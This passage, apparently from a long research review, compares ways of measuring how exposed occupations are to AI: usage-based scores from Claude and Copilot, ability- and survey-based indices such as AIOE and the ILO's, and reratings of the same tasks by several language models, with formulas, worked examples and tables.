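| Whole job | 100% | | | 0.50 |

A job in which Claude helps with every task but automates none would also score 0.50. An employer could probably do without some of the report writer's hours, but it's less obvious that the employer could do without anyone in the second job.

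Observed exposure uses the 2023 beta only to filter tasks, so an E2 task, which gets half credit in beta, can count in full once people use Claude for it. An occupation made up entirely of such tasks could in principle reach an observed exposure of 1. The measure also uses the volume of use only as a filter, so a task with 100 observations gets the same credit as one with 100,000.

Massenkoff and McCrory acknowledge that every step involves a judgement call, such as how much use is "significant" and how much more automation should count than augmentation. They report that the ranking of occupations hardly changes under many other choices. That is reassuring for studies that rely on the ranking, but it doesn't show whether the scores themselves are too high or too low.

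### Theoretical and observed coverage

The best-known result is the gap between what models could do and what people use Claude for. In computer and mathematical occupations, Anthropic estimates theoretical coverage at 94 percent of tasks and observed coverage at 33 percent. Theoretical coverage in office and administrative work is 90 percent.

The gap between the two percentages is real, but part of it comes from differences in scoring. The 94 percent figure probably gives full credit to tasks that need extra software, although Anthropic labels it as beta, the measure that gives those tasks half credit. With half credit, a score of 94 percent would require at least 88 percent of working time to go to tasks that a model can speed up alone, and the 2023 raters put only about one task in seven in that class across all occupations. The 33 percent figure gives only half credit to augmentation,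 so people may use Claude for tasks that take up anywhere from 33 to 66 percent of working time in these occupations.

Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure, at 74.5 percent, ahead of customer service representatives at 70.1 percent and data entry keyers at 67.1 percent, according to the table that The Decoder reproduces. Customer service ranks high largely because firms use Claude through the API to handle this work inside their own systems.

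Most occupations score far lower. Steele and Cruz calculate a mean of 0.08 across 872 occupations, and Mouchel and colleagues find a positive value for only 7.6 percent of the tasks they could match. About 30 percent of American workers work in occupations that score exactly zero, including cooks, bartenders, lifeguards and motorcycle mechanics.

As with beta, workers with high scores are better paid and better educated. In the three months before ChatGPT's release, the most exposed quarter of workers earned 47 percent more on average than workers with zero exposure, and 17.4 percent of them had graduate degrees, compared with 4.5 percent of the zero-exposure group. Massenkoff and McCrory compare these two groups when they look for effects on unemployment and on the hiring of 22- to 25-year-olds.

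To check the score, Anthropic compared it with the BLS's employment projections for 2024 to 2034. Projected growth was 0.6 percentage points lower for every additional 10 percentage points of observed exposure, while beta alone showed no such relationship. This is only modest support for the score, because the projections are forecasts, not evidence that exposed occupations have shrunk.

### Microsoft's applicability score

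Researchers at Microsoft had published a different usage-based score eight months earlier in *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025). They used about 200,000 American conversations with Bing Copilot, a free chatbot, from January to September 2024. They matched conversations to O\*NET's 332 "intermediate work activities", which many occupations share, rather than to tasks specific to one occupation. One conversation can match several activities.

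They also classified each conversation twice, by what the user wanted to achieve and by what the AI did. If a user asks for help with a broken computer, the user's activity is resolving computer problems, while the AI's is advising others on technology. The two sets of activities had nothing in common in 40 percent of conversations. Each side gets its own score, and the overall figure is the average of the two:

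applicability = sum over activities of (importance to the occupation × completion rate × scope share), counting only activities with at least 0.05 percent of use

The completion rate is the share of conversations in which Copilot finished what the user wanted, as judged by a language model. The scope share is the share in which Copilot showed it could handle at least a moderate part of the activity. Suppose an occupation has two equally important activities and only one is common enough on Copilot to count. If that activity has a completion rate of 0.8 and a scope share of 0.5, the occupation scores 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.20.

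Interpreters, writers, mathematicians and sales representatives score near the top. Weighted by employment, the applicability score correlates at 0.73 with the 2023 ratings but only 0.13 with wages. Retail sales workers average 0.30, slightly more than computer occupations at 0.29, whereas programmers come first in Anthropic's ranking. One likely reason for the difference is that a shopper who asks Copilot about a product can add to the AI side of the score for sales staff, even though nobody in the conversation was working in sales. Anthropic counts only work-related use, which should exclude most such conversations.

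Tomlinson and colleagues chose the 0.05 percent cutoff so that as few occupations as possible would have all or none of their activities covered. Other cutoffs barely change the order of occupations but change the level of the scores a lot, so they recommend using the scores for comparisons. Their classifier is only moderately reliable. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, human annotators agreed with each other at about 0.51 and with the model at about 0.40. The disagreement is mainly due to overlap between the activities.

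Microsoft has since applied the method to newer conversations from M365 Copilot, which is built into its office software, in *AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Groups of information-work occupations scored 40 percent or more, and groups of physical occupations scored 25 percent or less. The levels of these scores can't be compared directly with the 2024 figures because they come from a workplace product and a later period. The BLS has begun to use the 2024 applicability scores in its AI exposure categories. Google has published a similar mapping of Gemini use to O\*NET tasks.

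### What usage records add

Usage records show whether people have found a model worth trying for a task, which raters in 2023 could only guess. For example, the raters gave the highest exposure score to the task of authorising drug refills and informing pharmacies. Massenkoff and McCrory agree that a model could speed up this task, but they found no sign of anyone using Claude for it. Legal rules, missing software or the need for a human check could explain this. Employers are unlikely to hire fewer people because of a tool that nobody uses, so a score that leaves out such tasks should be more relevant to hiring.

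Usage records also distinguish delegating a task to AI from getting help with it, which beta can't do, and researchers can update them without rating 19,000 tasks again. Anthropic's January 2026 Economic Index report added a related measure that weights each task by how often Claude succeeds at it and how important it is to the job. Data entry keyers and database architects stood out because Claude did well on much of their work.

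### One company's users

Claude's users are unrepresentative of the workforce. *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) reports that computer and mathematical occupations account for 3.4 percent of American employment but 32 percent of consumer conversations with Claude and 52 percent of those from business customers. Food preparation workers account for 8.8 percent of employment and 0.7 percent of conversations.

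Conversations don't always reveal who is working on what. A question about nutrition may come from a dietitian or from someone on a diet. Yin and Ogut cite Bick, Blandin, Deming and Schumacher, who found that more than 15 percent of OpenAI's chats were assigned to the task "edit written materials or documents", though only 1.6 percent of workers are in occupations that list it. When Bick and colleagues asked workers directly how they used AI, the answers correlated at less than 0.4 with the shares from chat records.

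Yin and Ogut tested whether the choice of platform matters for research by rebuilding the Anthropic score with usage data from different products and dates. They ran the same regression with ten usage-based measures on American census survey data from 2015 to 2024. The estimated effect on employment after 2022 varied by a factor of 1.9. A rise of one standard deviation in exposure was associated with a fall in employment of 0.12 percentage points with the earliest consumer data from Claude and 0.22 points with the latest. In a separate comparison, replacing consumer data with business data made the estimate positive, but the positive estimates were not statistically significant, so they are weak evidence of an actual reversal.

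Yin and Ogut also rescaled the scores to weight each occupation by its share of employment instead of its share of conversations. This shrank the estimate by 93 percent for the Claude-based score and by 42 percent for Microsoft's.

The 93 percent figure is probably too harsh on observed exposure. Yin and Ogut treat the score as if it rose with an occupation's share of conversations, but in the published formula additional conversations make no difference once a task has reached 100. The rescaling also favours large occupations, and it moved customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers to the top. Yin and Ogut note that if a score consisted only of conversation shares, the correction would reduce it to the size of each occupation. Their results are good evidence that the choice of platform can change a finding, but they don't establish the right estimate.

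Combining data from different platforms is another possible remedy. Steele and Cruz built a score from both Claude and ChatGPT records, without using the 2023 ratings. But the public ChatGPT data covered only 41 very general activities, and they had to choose how much exposure to assign to each level of use. For example, they assumed that AI could do 80 percent of a task in the top 5 percent of tasks by Claude use, and 5 percent of a task with no recorded use. Their occupation scores ranged from 5 to 62 percent with the Claude data alone, but only from 27 to 40 percent with the ChatGPT data alone. Much of that difference probably comes from the coarser data and these assumptions rather than from how people use the two products.

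### What a zero means

A zero in observed exposure can mean that nobody uses AI for the task, but it can also mean that people use another company's model or a specialised product, or that the task is too rare to reach 100 observations. Mouchel and colleagues give the example of lawyers, who may rely on legal research services that don't appear in Claude's records. Tasks in small occupations can also fall short of the threshold, because a few thousand workers may not produce enough conversations even if many use Claude every week.

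These zeros are a particular problem in hiring studies, which often use occupations with no observed exposure as the comparison group. If other AI products reduce hiring in some of those occupations, the studies will tend to understate AI's effect.

Workers' own accounts also suggest that the scores may be too low. Anthropic (2026) linked survey responses to the usage records of about 9,700 people. Respondents said that AI could do a larger share of their tasks than the observed exposure of their occupations suggests. But they were estimating what AI *could* do, and all of them already used Claude fairly often. About 30 percent of respondents worked in computer and mathematical occupations, and only 12 percent were women.

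### The filter from 2023

Observed exposure depends partly on the 2023 scores, because a task with a beta of zero can't get a positive value however often people use Claude for it. Steele and Cruz calculate that this filter excludes about 44 percent of tasks. It makes little difference to the current scores, since only 3 percent of recorded Claude use falls on these tasks. It could matter more as models improve, because the 2023 raters had a much more limited model in mind.

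The filter also makes agreement between the two scores less informative. Observed exposure and beta have a correlation of 0.64 across occupations in Mouchel and colleagues' data, but the filter itself produces some of that correlation. A stricter test is whether beta can identify the tasks with recorded use among those that passed the filter. Using beta to choose between a task with recorded use and one without gives the right answer about 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This is partly because beta can only be 0.5 or 1 for these tasks, but the result also means that the usage records contain a good deal of information that the 2023 ratings lack.

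### A score that moves

Usage-based scores change as the product and its users change. Anthropic (2026) reported in March that use of Claude.ai had become more varied since November 2025, with the ten most common tasks making up a smaller share of use. By June, long sessions in which Claude works largely on its own had become so common that Anthropic revised how it collects and classifies the data. A higher score in a later release can therefore reflect wider adoption, a different mix of users or a new method.

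Yin and Ogut found a rank correlation of 0.85 between the first and fifth releases of Claude usage data, fourteen months apart, but 41.8 percent of occupations had moved to a different quarter of the ranking. A study that compares the most exposed quarter with the rest could therefore have a noticeably different list of occupations depending on which release it used.

Timing is also a problem, because Massenkoff and McCrory measured use in late 2025, while most hiring studies start with the release of ChatGPT in 2022. If firms cut staff for reasons unrelated to AI and then used Claude to cover the work, the affected occupations would show both weak hiring and high observed exposure. The 2023 ratings avoid this problem because the raters made them before most firms had adopted generative AI.

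## Scores built from abilities and worker surveys, and how far scores agree

Researchers can also use scores that don't depend on the 2023 rubric or on one company's users. The AI Occupational Exposure index (AIOE) starts from human abilities instead of tasks, and the International Labour Organization's index starts from ratings by Polish workers. If the different scores ranked occupations in the same order, a hiring study could use any of them.

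### The AI Occupational Exposure index

The AIOE score is older than ChatGPT. *Occupational, Industry, and Geographic Exposure to Artificial Intelligence* (Felten, Raj and Seamans, 2021) links ten applications of AI to the 52 abilities that O\*NET uses to describe occupations. The applications include translation, image recognition, language modelling and real-time video games, and the abilities include oral comprehension, inductive reasoning and arm-hand steadiness.

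The links come from a survey of 2,000 Americans on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. According to Steele and Cruz, 200 people considered each application and judged whether it could be used for each ability. Their answers give every pair a relatedness score, and two formulas turn these into a score for the occupation:

ability exposure = sum over the ten applications of (application weight × relatedness to the ability)

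AIOE = sum over abilities of (ability exposure × prevalence × importance) / sum over abilities of (prevalence × importance)

O\*NET supplies the prevalence and importance of each ability in each occupation. In the 2021 version, every application has a weight of 1. If inductive reasoning has an exposure of 6 and arm-hand steadiness an exposure of 2, a job where reasoning has three times the weight of steadiness scores (3 × 6 + 1 × 2) / 4 = 5, and a job with the opposite weights scores 3. The final scores are standardised, so a score of 1 means one standard deviation above the average occupation. AIOE scores can therefore rank jobs, but they don't estimate how much of a job AI could do.

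Surgeons and meat slaughterers both need dexterity and steady hands, but surgeons score much higher on AI exposure because they also need deductive reasoning and problem solving. No rater had to judge whether AI could operate on a patient. Accountants are in the 99th percentile and mathematical technicians in the 68th, even though both jobs need a lot of cognitive skill. Felten and colleagues attribute this gap to the other abilities the jobs require, which are mostly sensory for accountants and much more often physical for the technicians, but that is an odd reason to expect AI to change accounting more.

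After ChatGPT came out, Felten, Raj and Seamans (2023) adapted their index in *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?* by setting the weight of every application except language modelling to zero. The new scores have a correlation of 0.979 with the old ones, but only four occupations are in the top 20 of both versions. Genetic counsellors, financial examiners and actuaries led the original list, while telemarketers lead the new one, in which 14 of the top 20 occupations are college and university teachers.

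Both results can be true because a high correlation mostly reflects the gap between office work and manual work, as it does with beta. A study that compares the most exposed occupations with the rest depends more on the top of the list.

Researchers can also base exposure scores on AI test results instead of crowdsourced opinions. *Revisiting the occupational impact of AI in the generative AI era* (2026), from the European Commission's research centre, links 352 AI benchmarks to 14 cognitive abilities and 127 occupation groups. This lets researchers track exposure from 2008 to 2024 as AI research changes.

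### The International Labour Organization's index

The United Nations' International Labour Organization (ILO) published the latest version of its index in 2025. The index uses the International Standard Classification of Occupations (ISCO), which many countries outside the United States use or adapt. ISCO has no detailed task lists like O\*NET's, so the ILO team began with Polish data that divide occupations into 29,753 tasks.

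According to *The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), the team next asked 1,640 workers to judge the automation potential of a representative sample of 2,861 tasks. Experts reviewed the answers, and the team trained a model on the corrected ratings to predict scores for other tasks. The team then combined the task scores into a score for each detailed ISCO occupation.

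Surveying workers partly answers the complaint that raters don't do the jobs they rate. Workers know what a task involves but may not know what AI can do, so it makes sense to have experts check their ratings. But people rated just under a tenth of the Polish tasks, so most of the detail still comes from a model.

About 25 percent of workers worldwide have occupations with some exposure, and 3.3 percent are in the most exposed category, according to Párraga Pérez's *Generative AI and Jobs* (2025), a summary of the index on a European Union website. Clerical jobs are the most exposed. Pawel Gmyrek, the index's lead author, told eTrade for all that the results point to job transformation, not a "job apocalypse".

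The ILO gives each occupation the same score in every country, which probably overstates exposure in poorer countries. *Disruption without Dividend?* (Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler, 2026) found that workers there do far fewer non-routine analytical tasks, even in occupations with high scores. AIOE has the same problem. *Workers' Exposure to AI Across Development Stages* (Lewandowski, Madoń and Park, 2025) adapted it to surveys of what individual workers do. Exposure was about 0.8 US standard deviations lower in low-income countries than in high-income countries, largely because people in the same occupation do different tasks in different countries.

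### Automation or assistance

The ILO index also uses the spread of task scores within an occupation. Gmyrek's chart *Occupational exposure to Generative AI* shows six categories: not exposed, minimal exposure, and four "gradients" of rising exposure. The categories depend on two figures:

mean = sum of the task scores / number of tasks

spread = square root of the average squared distance between a task's score and the mean

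Two hypothetical jobs have four tasks each. The first job's tasks score 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.7, and the second's score 0.3, 0.4, 0.9 and 1.0. Both have a mean of 0.65, but the standard deviation is 0.05 for the first and 0.30 for the second. AI could do much of every task in the first job, so automation of the whole job looks more likely. In the second, AI could take over two tasks and leave a person with the other two, which looks more like assistance. Occupations with a high mean and a low standard deviation are placed in the highest gradient.

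Using the spread is sensible because an average leaves it out, but the test is indirect. A score of 0.65 on every task could also mean that a person has to finish every task, so that AI would assist throughout. The spread also doesn't show how much the tasks depend on each other.

Felten and colleagues deliberately leave open whether AI would assist workers or replace them. They point out that a language model could suggest lines to a telemarketer during a call or make the call itself, and AIOE is the same in both cases. Pizzinelli and colleagues later combined AIOE with O\*NET data on working conditions and job preparation to estimate where AI would complement workers, as *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* notes. In *Global Automation Atlas*, Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026) try to separate the two kinds of exposure task by task and country by country.

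Asking a rater directly about automation may not do much to distinguish it from time savings. Besides their better-known scores, Eloundou and colleagues had GPT-4 rate how fully a language model could automate each task, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. Steele and Cruz report that these ratings have a correlation of about 0.94 with beta across tasks. GPT-4 gave nearly the same answer whether asked if a model could do a task or save time on it, perhaps because a one-line task description contains too little information to tell the two apart.

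### How far the scores agree

In *The Privilege of Exposure*, Mishra (2026) compared three scores across the 130 occupation groups in India's labour force survey. AIOE and the human-rated beta had a rank correlation of 0.92, and their rank correlations with the ILO index were 0.81 to 0.83. The correlations with the ILO index are better evidence that the scores agree than the 0.92 is, because AIOE and beta both rely on O\*NET, while the ILO index doesn't use American task data.

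Even so, much of this agreement may come from the scores separating office jobs from other jobs. Murugan and colleagues averaged the ILO scores by country and found that the white-collar share of employment explained 91 percent of the variation in those averages. A country's average exposure predicted how much its people used Claude, but it added almost nothing to a prediction based on white-collar share and national income.

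Pay shows where the scores part ways. Among about 45,800 salaried Indian graduates, Mishra found that one standard deviation more exposure went with earnings 20 log points (about 22 percent) higher on AIOE and 18.4 log points higher on beta. The ILO score had no clear straight-line relationship with pay. Mishra's curved estimate was:

change in log pay = 0.189 × exposure − 0.090 × exposure²

Pay rises with the ILO index until exposure is about one standard deviation above average and then falls, because the highest-ranked occupations are mostly clerical. An "exposed" group chosen with AIOE will therefore contain more well-paid professionals than one chosen with the ILO index, and employers may change their hiring of the two groups for different reasons.

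Older scores disagree much more. Steele and Cruz compared seven scores, including three from before the language-model boom. Frey and Osborne (2017) estimated the probability that a whole job could be automated, using nine O\*NET variables for hard-to-automate skills. Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2018) had crowdworkers rate work activities against a checklist for machine learning. Webb (2020) matched verbs and objects in the titles of AI patents with those in O\*NET's task descriptions.

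| Score | Main ingredient | Two most exposed occupations | Jobs that tend to score higher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frey and Osborne | Skills that are hard to automate | Telemarketers, insurance underwriters | Lower-paid |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Crowd ratings of activities | Mechanical drafters, morticians | No clear pattern |
| Webb | AI patents | Wastewater treatment operators, civil engineering technicians | Higher-paid |
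| AIOE (2021) | Crowd ratings of abilities | Genetic counsellors, financial examiners | Higher-paid |
| Eloundou and colleagues (automation ratings) | GPT-4 ratings of tasks | Telephone operators, telemarketers | Higher-paid |
| Massenkoff and McCrory | Claude use and 2023 ratings | Computer programmers, customer service representatives | Higher-paid |
| Steele and Cruz | Claude and ChatGPT use | Data warehousing specialists, business intelligence analysts | Higher-paid |

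The two usage-based scores agree best, with a correlation of 0.89, but both draw on Claude records from 2025. AIOE and the GPT-4 ratings also agree fairly well. The three older scores agree little with each other or with the newer ones. The scores from Brynjolfsson and colleagues may agree poorly with the others partly because they hardly vary. Their standard deviation is only 0.11 on a scale from 1 to 5, so a small rating error can move an occupation far up or down the ranking.

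Clinical, counselling and school psychologists are in the AIOE top 20 in both 2021 and 2023, because their work relies heavily on language and reasoning. Frey and Osborne ranked psychologists among the workers least likely to be automated, because they counted social perceptiveness and caring for others as obstacles to automation. Both rankings can be reasonable, because a language model can help with a psychologist's notes and reading without being able to replace the psychologist.

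Wastewater treatment operators top Webb's ranking for another reason. Companies can patent hardware and scientific tools more easily than a new way of using a chatbot, so a score based on patents rates physical and technical work as more exposed. Physical jobs as a group have high exposure on Webb's measure but the lowest exposure when Steele and Cruz average the scores.

The disagreement partly reflects a change in what people expect from the technology. The ILO's *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026) says that earlier measures pointed to lower-paid, routine jobs and newer ones to "brain work". Acemoglu and colleagues, whom Steele and Cruz cite, studied American job ads from 2010 to 2018 and found that AIOE was somewhat better than two other older scores, Webb's and the machine-learning checklist, at predicting which firms would advertise more AI jobs. But the study tested AI adoption before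 ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence about whether firms now hire fewer people.

### Combining the scores

In *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk*, Frank, Ahn and Moro (2025) compared an even wider range of measures, including computer use, routine work and exposure to robots. For pairs of scores, they calculated R², the share of the variation in one score that the other explains. The median R² was 0.068, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.26 or −0.26. Some pairs were negatively correlated. For example, Webb's software score tended to be lower in occupations that used computers more.

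These figures are consistent with Mishra's correlation of 0.92, because Mishra compared three recent scores for AI, while Frank and colleagues included measures from two decades that cover quite different technologies. The jobs exposed to robots are unlikely to be the same ones exposed to language models.

They then tested the scores against claims for unemployment benefits from 2010 to 2020. For each occupation group, state and month, they calculated:

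unemployment risk = people receiving benefits / (people receiving benefits + people employed)

The best single score, from Arntz and colleagues, explained 10.7 percent of the variation in this risk. Frey and Osborne's explained 0.1 percent. Frank and colleagues also put twelve scores into one LASSO regression, a method that weights each variable and can drop unhelpful ones. Together the scores explained 29.8 percent. A model with only education, skills, year, month and state explained 57.4 percent, and adding the scores raised this to 75.5 percent.

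The improvement is large, but it isn't good evidence that exposure to language models causes unemployment. In the combined model without controls, the largest positive weights were on computer use and the automation score from Arntz and colleagues. The 2023 language-model score had a negative weight, so with the other scores held equal, more exposed occupations had lower unemployment risk. The data also end before ChatGPT was released.

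Another problem is that Frank and colleagues had benefit claims only for the 23 two-digit SOC occupation groups. With twelve scores and so few groups, a regression can largely fit each group's usual level of unemployment, whatever the scores measure. The skill controls should account for some of the differences between groups, and the researchers also tested their predictions on data they had held back. But those data probably came from the same groups, so the test doesn't show that the combination of scores would work for an occupation that wasn't used to fit the model.

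Steele and Cruz combine scores more simply, by standardising five of them and taking the average. They leave out Frey and Osborne's score as an outlier and Massenkoff and McCrory's as too similar to their own. The average depends less on any one method and doesn't need unemployment data to set the weights. But an occupation that ranks near the top on one score and near the bottom on another ends up in the middle, where it looks the same as an occupation that ranks near the middle on every score.

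## Rating the same tasks again with newer models

Two exposure scores can disagree because they measure different things. A stricter test is to give several raters the same tasks and see whether their answers match. This is slow and expensive with human raters, but a researcher can put the same questions to several language models at little cost. Three research teams have now done so with models newer than the 2023 version of GPT-4.

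### One rubric, several models

Yin and colleagues applied the 2023 rubric to the O\*NET tasks with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* reports that average exposure ranged from 0.14 to 0.51 and that the models gave the same label to 57 to 73 percent of tasks. In 2023, GPT-4 and the human raters agreed on 65.6 percent, so the newer models seem to disagree with each other about as much as GPT-4 disagreed with people. The models differed even more on the most exposed jobs. According to Northwestern University, one model put 3 percent of occupations at high risk and another put 51 percent. Claude rated accountants as highly exposed, while Gemini ranked them much lower.

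Part of the 3.6-fold spread may reflect changes in the technology rather than disagreement about it. Northwestern University lists the original GPT-4 among the models compared, and Yin's IZA World of Labor opinion piece, *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), links the range to "high direct exposure". GPT-4's average for direct exposure in 2023 was also 0.14, so the low end of the range may be that old figure. If it is, newer models may rate more tasks as exposed partly because language models can now do more.

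The choice of model also changed labour-market results. Yin and colleagues ran the same difference-in-differences analysis with each set of ratings, and the estimated effect for individual workers varied by a factor of 2.4. For counties, the estimate went from a significant negative effect to a positive one that was not statistically significant. IZA World of Labor presents the positive estimate as a prediction of employment gains, but an insignificant result doesn't support that prediction.

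Differences in scale can produce some of this variation. Suppose developer postings fall by 12 percentage points relative to clerk postings. If one model scores developers 0.2 higher than clerks, the estimated effect of moving from zero to full exposure is a fall of 12 / 0.2 = 60 points. If another model scores them 0.6 higher, the same fall in postings gives an estimate of 20 points. Stretching a scale evenly doesn't change the sign of the estimate, so for the county result to change sign, the models must also have differed in which places they rated as more exposed, or in the relative spacing of their scores.

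Random errors in a score usually make an estimated effect look smaller. Yin and colleagues describe the errors here as "non-classical", meaning they are related to the kind of work a model is rating. Such errors can shrink, exaggerate or reverse an effect, and collecting more job postings does not remove them.

### Stable rankings and unstable levels

Yin told Northwestern University that the models' rankings of jobs "barely correlate with each other". Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2025) found much better agreement on rankings in a British study, *Nine Raters, One Index*, which they have since revised with models from 2026. They paired each of 44 work activities from the British Skills and Employment Surveys, such as writing long documents or pushing heavy objects, with each of 25 occupation groups, which gives 1,100 "cells". Nine models rated every cell: five from OpenAI, three from Google,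 and GLM 5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai.

The models did not have to choose a single class. They gave a probability for each of the four classes in the 2023 rubric, with a time saving of 25 percent as the threshold instead of 50. Henseke and colleagues then calculated:

cell exposure = P(E1) + 0.5 × (P(E2) + P(E3))

job exposure = sum over activities of (importance × cell exposure) / sum over activities of importance

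If a model gives a cell probabilities of 0.3 for E0, 0.4 for E1, 0.2 for E2 and 0.1 for E3, the cell scores 0.4 + 0.5 × (0.2 + 0.1) = 0.55. Workers rate how important each activity is to their own job, from 0 (plays no part) to 1 (essential), so two workers in the same occupation can have different scores. The main weakness of this design is that the 44 activities cover only about a third of working time. The score is calculated as if the rest of the job were similarly exposed, which is a better predictor of who reports using AI than treating the remaining time as wholly exposed or wholly unexposed.

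The nine models ranked the cells similarly. Rank correlations between pairs of models were between 0.74 and 0.92, with a median of 0.81. But the models' scores differed in level. Average exposure in British jobs ranged from 0.29 to 0.46 depending on the model, and the share of jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1 percent to 38 percent.

The second range is so wide because most jobs score within a narrow band, so a modest shift in the average moves many of them across the cutoff. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.10, which is close to what several of the ratings show. If the average rises from 0.29 to 0.46, the share of jobs scoring above 0.5 rises from about 2 percent to about 34 percent. The reported percentage of "highly exposed" jobs therefore depends mostly on how high the chosen model tends to score jobs overall.

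### What changes a rating

Henseke and colleagues also measured which parts of the rating process matter most. They changed one feature at a time and calculated how consistently the ratings ordered the cells. A reliability of 1 means that the order stays the same, and a model that gives higher ratings across the board does not lower the reliability.

| What changes | Ratings compared | Reliability of one rating | Reliability of their average |
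| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random seed, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 0.962 | 0.992 |
| Random seed, GPT-4o | 5 | 0.891 | 0.976 |
| Wording of the prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | 0.845 | 0.956 |
| Model version, OpenAI | 5 | 0.841 | 0.963 |
| Model version, Google | 3 | 0.745 | 0.897 |
| Vendor | 3 | 0.756 | 0.903 |

Rerunning the same model with a new random seed, which sets the chance element in its answers, hardly changes the ranking. Small changes to the prompt, such as including fewer worked examples, change it more. Switching from one Google model to another changes the ranking about as much as switching to another company's model. A researcher who compares only the latest model from each of three companies would miss the differences between generations of each company's models.

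In their earlier experiments, Mouchel and colleagues found that more than a fifth of labels changed when they raised the randomness setting. This is compatible with the finding by Henseke and colleagues, who used a low setting and collected probabilities. If the probability a model assigns to E1 falls from 51 to 49 percent, a single label may change even though the probability has barely moved.

The wording of the rubric had a larger effect than the choice of model. When Gemini 2.5 Pro used the original 2023 rubric, which asks for one class, its ranking of the cells had a correlation of only 0.57 with its ranking under the new rubric, lower than the correlation between any two of the nine models. This is partly because the old rubric allows only three values, which creates ties. Average exposure rose to 0.54 with the old rubric, higher than any of the nine models gave with the new one.

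This probably explains part of the conflict with Yin and colleagues, who used the one-class rubric. The British cells also include activities such as heavy lifting, which every model puts near the bottom, and including such easy cases makes the correlation higher. Easy cases also raise the correlations in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, which rates how well developers could train an AI on each task by trial and feedback. Tasks that need a physical body, about 44 percent of the total, automatically get zero. When two other models rated the same tasks, their occupation scores had correlations of about 0.97 with the main model's, but much of that agreement is about which occupations involve physical work.

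Changing the time threshold has nearly the opposite effect to changing the rubric. It alters how many jobs count as exposed but has little effect on how they rank. When Henseke and colleagues raised the threshold from 25 to 50 percent and changed nothing else in the prompt, the share of jobs scoring above 0.5 fell from 29 to 4 percent. The new ranking had a correlation of 0.90 with the old one and predicted workers' reported use of AI about equally well.

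### A bias that every rater shares

Averaging several raters removes errors that differ between them. For *k* equally reliable raters, the standard formula is:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

A single rating in the British study has a reliability of 0.75, so nine of them reach 9 × 0.75 / (1 + 8 × 0.75) = 0.96. This looks like near-perfect measurement, but the formula only counts errors on which the raters differ. Henseke and colleagues write each rating as a sum:

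rating = true exposure + bias shared by all raters + the rater's own tendency + error specific to that rater and cell

Suppose a cell's true exposure is 0.30 and every model overrates it by about 0.20. Three models might return 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55, which average 0.50. They could return the same three numbers if the true exposure were 0.50 and the models had no shared bias. Adding a hundred more models with the same bias would only make the average of 0.50 look more certain.

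The models may share a bias because they learned from overlapping texts, including years of articles about which jobs AI threatens, and they may partly repeat the opinions common in those articles. Checking the scores against surveys of workers doesn't fully solve the problem, since workers read the same articles. A worker who has heard that AI is good at solving problems may be quicker to call problem-solving software "AI" and may never notice the AI in a grammar checker.

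Henseke and colleagues therefore looked for evidence that common opinion alone would not easily explain. Their scores predict the use of software that supports decisions, even though the survey question about it doesn't mention AI, and show no clear link to the use of automated machinery. Within an occupation, activities with higher ratings account for more of people's conversations with Claude. The scores also agree about as closely with the human ratings from 2023 (a correlation of 0.758) as with GPT-4's (0.753), which suggests that they do not just reflect a quirk of language models. The humans and the models could still share a mistake.

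Asirvatham, Mokski and Shleifer (2026) are more optimistic. In *GPT as a Measurement Tool*, they compared GPT with human annotators on more than a thousand tasks, such as judging how much a speech favours innovation. They found the two generally indistinguishable, and the results didn't depend on the exact prompting strategy. But nobody can check an exposure score by reading the text, as they could with a speech, because a one-line task description doesn't show how much time a model would save. Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research* similarly says that researchers cannot yet compare these predictions with evidence, so they cannot know whether the scores are correct.

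### How much credit latent exposure gets

Mouchel and colleagues designed their November 2026 index so that the raters would not have to rely on memory alone. Seven open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) rated 18,796 occupation-task pairs. For each pair, a program searched about 53,500 news articles and research abstracts and supplied up to five relevant passages. The models also received six facts about working conditions in the occupation, such as how often it involves face-to-face discussion. They had to split each task into smaller steps and label the task by the step that takes up most of the time.

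GPT-4 had rated 13.5 percent of tasks as directly exposed, meaning that a chatbot could do them by itself, and six of the seven new models gave a higher figure. The new models put only 12 to 24 percent of tasks in the latent or image-based classes, which cover what future software might add, compared with 41.4 percent for GPT-4.

Whether overall exposure is now higher or lower than in 2023 depends on how much a latent task counts. For the average task:

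average exposure = share of direct tasks + weight × share of latent tasks

The exposure score is the share of tasks rated direct plus a weight times the share rated latent. With GPT-4's labels, it is 0.135 + weight × 0.414. Suppose a new model rates 20 percent of tasks as direct and 18 percent as latent, which gives 0.20 + weight × 0.18. With a weight of 0, the new model's labels give a higher score, 0.20 against 0.135. With the usual weight of 0.5, they give a lower one, 0.29 against about 0.34. The two scores are equal at a weight of about 0.28.

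The same reversal appears in the number of American workers whose occupations score above 0.5:

| Weight on latent exposure | 2023 scores | New index | New index, fitted to Claude use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5.5 million | 13.9 million | 8.6 million |
| 0.25 | 10.5 million | 23.9 million | 16.8 million |
| 0.5 | 36.2 million | 39.0 million | 30.1 million |
| 0.75 | 61.5 million | 46.0 million | 38.0 million |
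| 1 | 74.1 million | 48.7 million | 45.0 million |

A newspaper could use this table to report either that AI exposure has more than doubled since 2023 or that it has fallen by a third.

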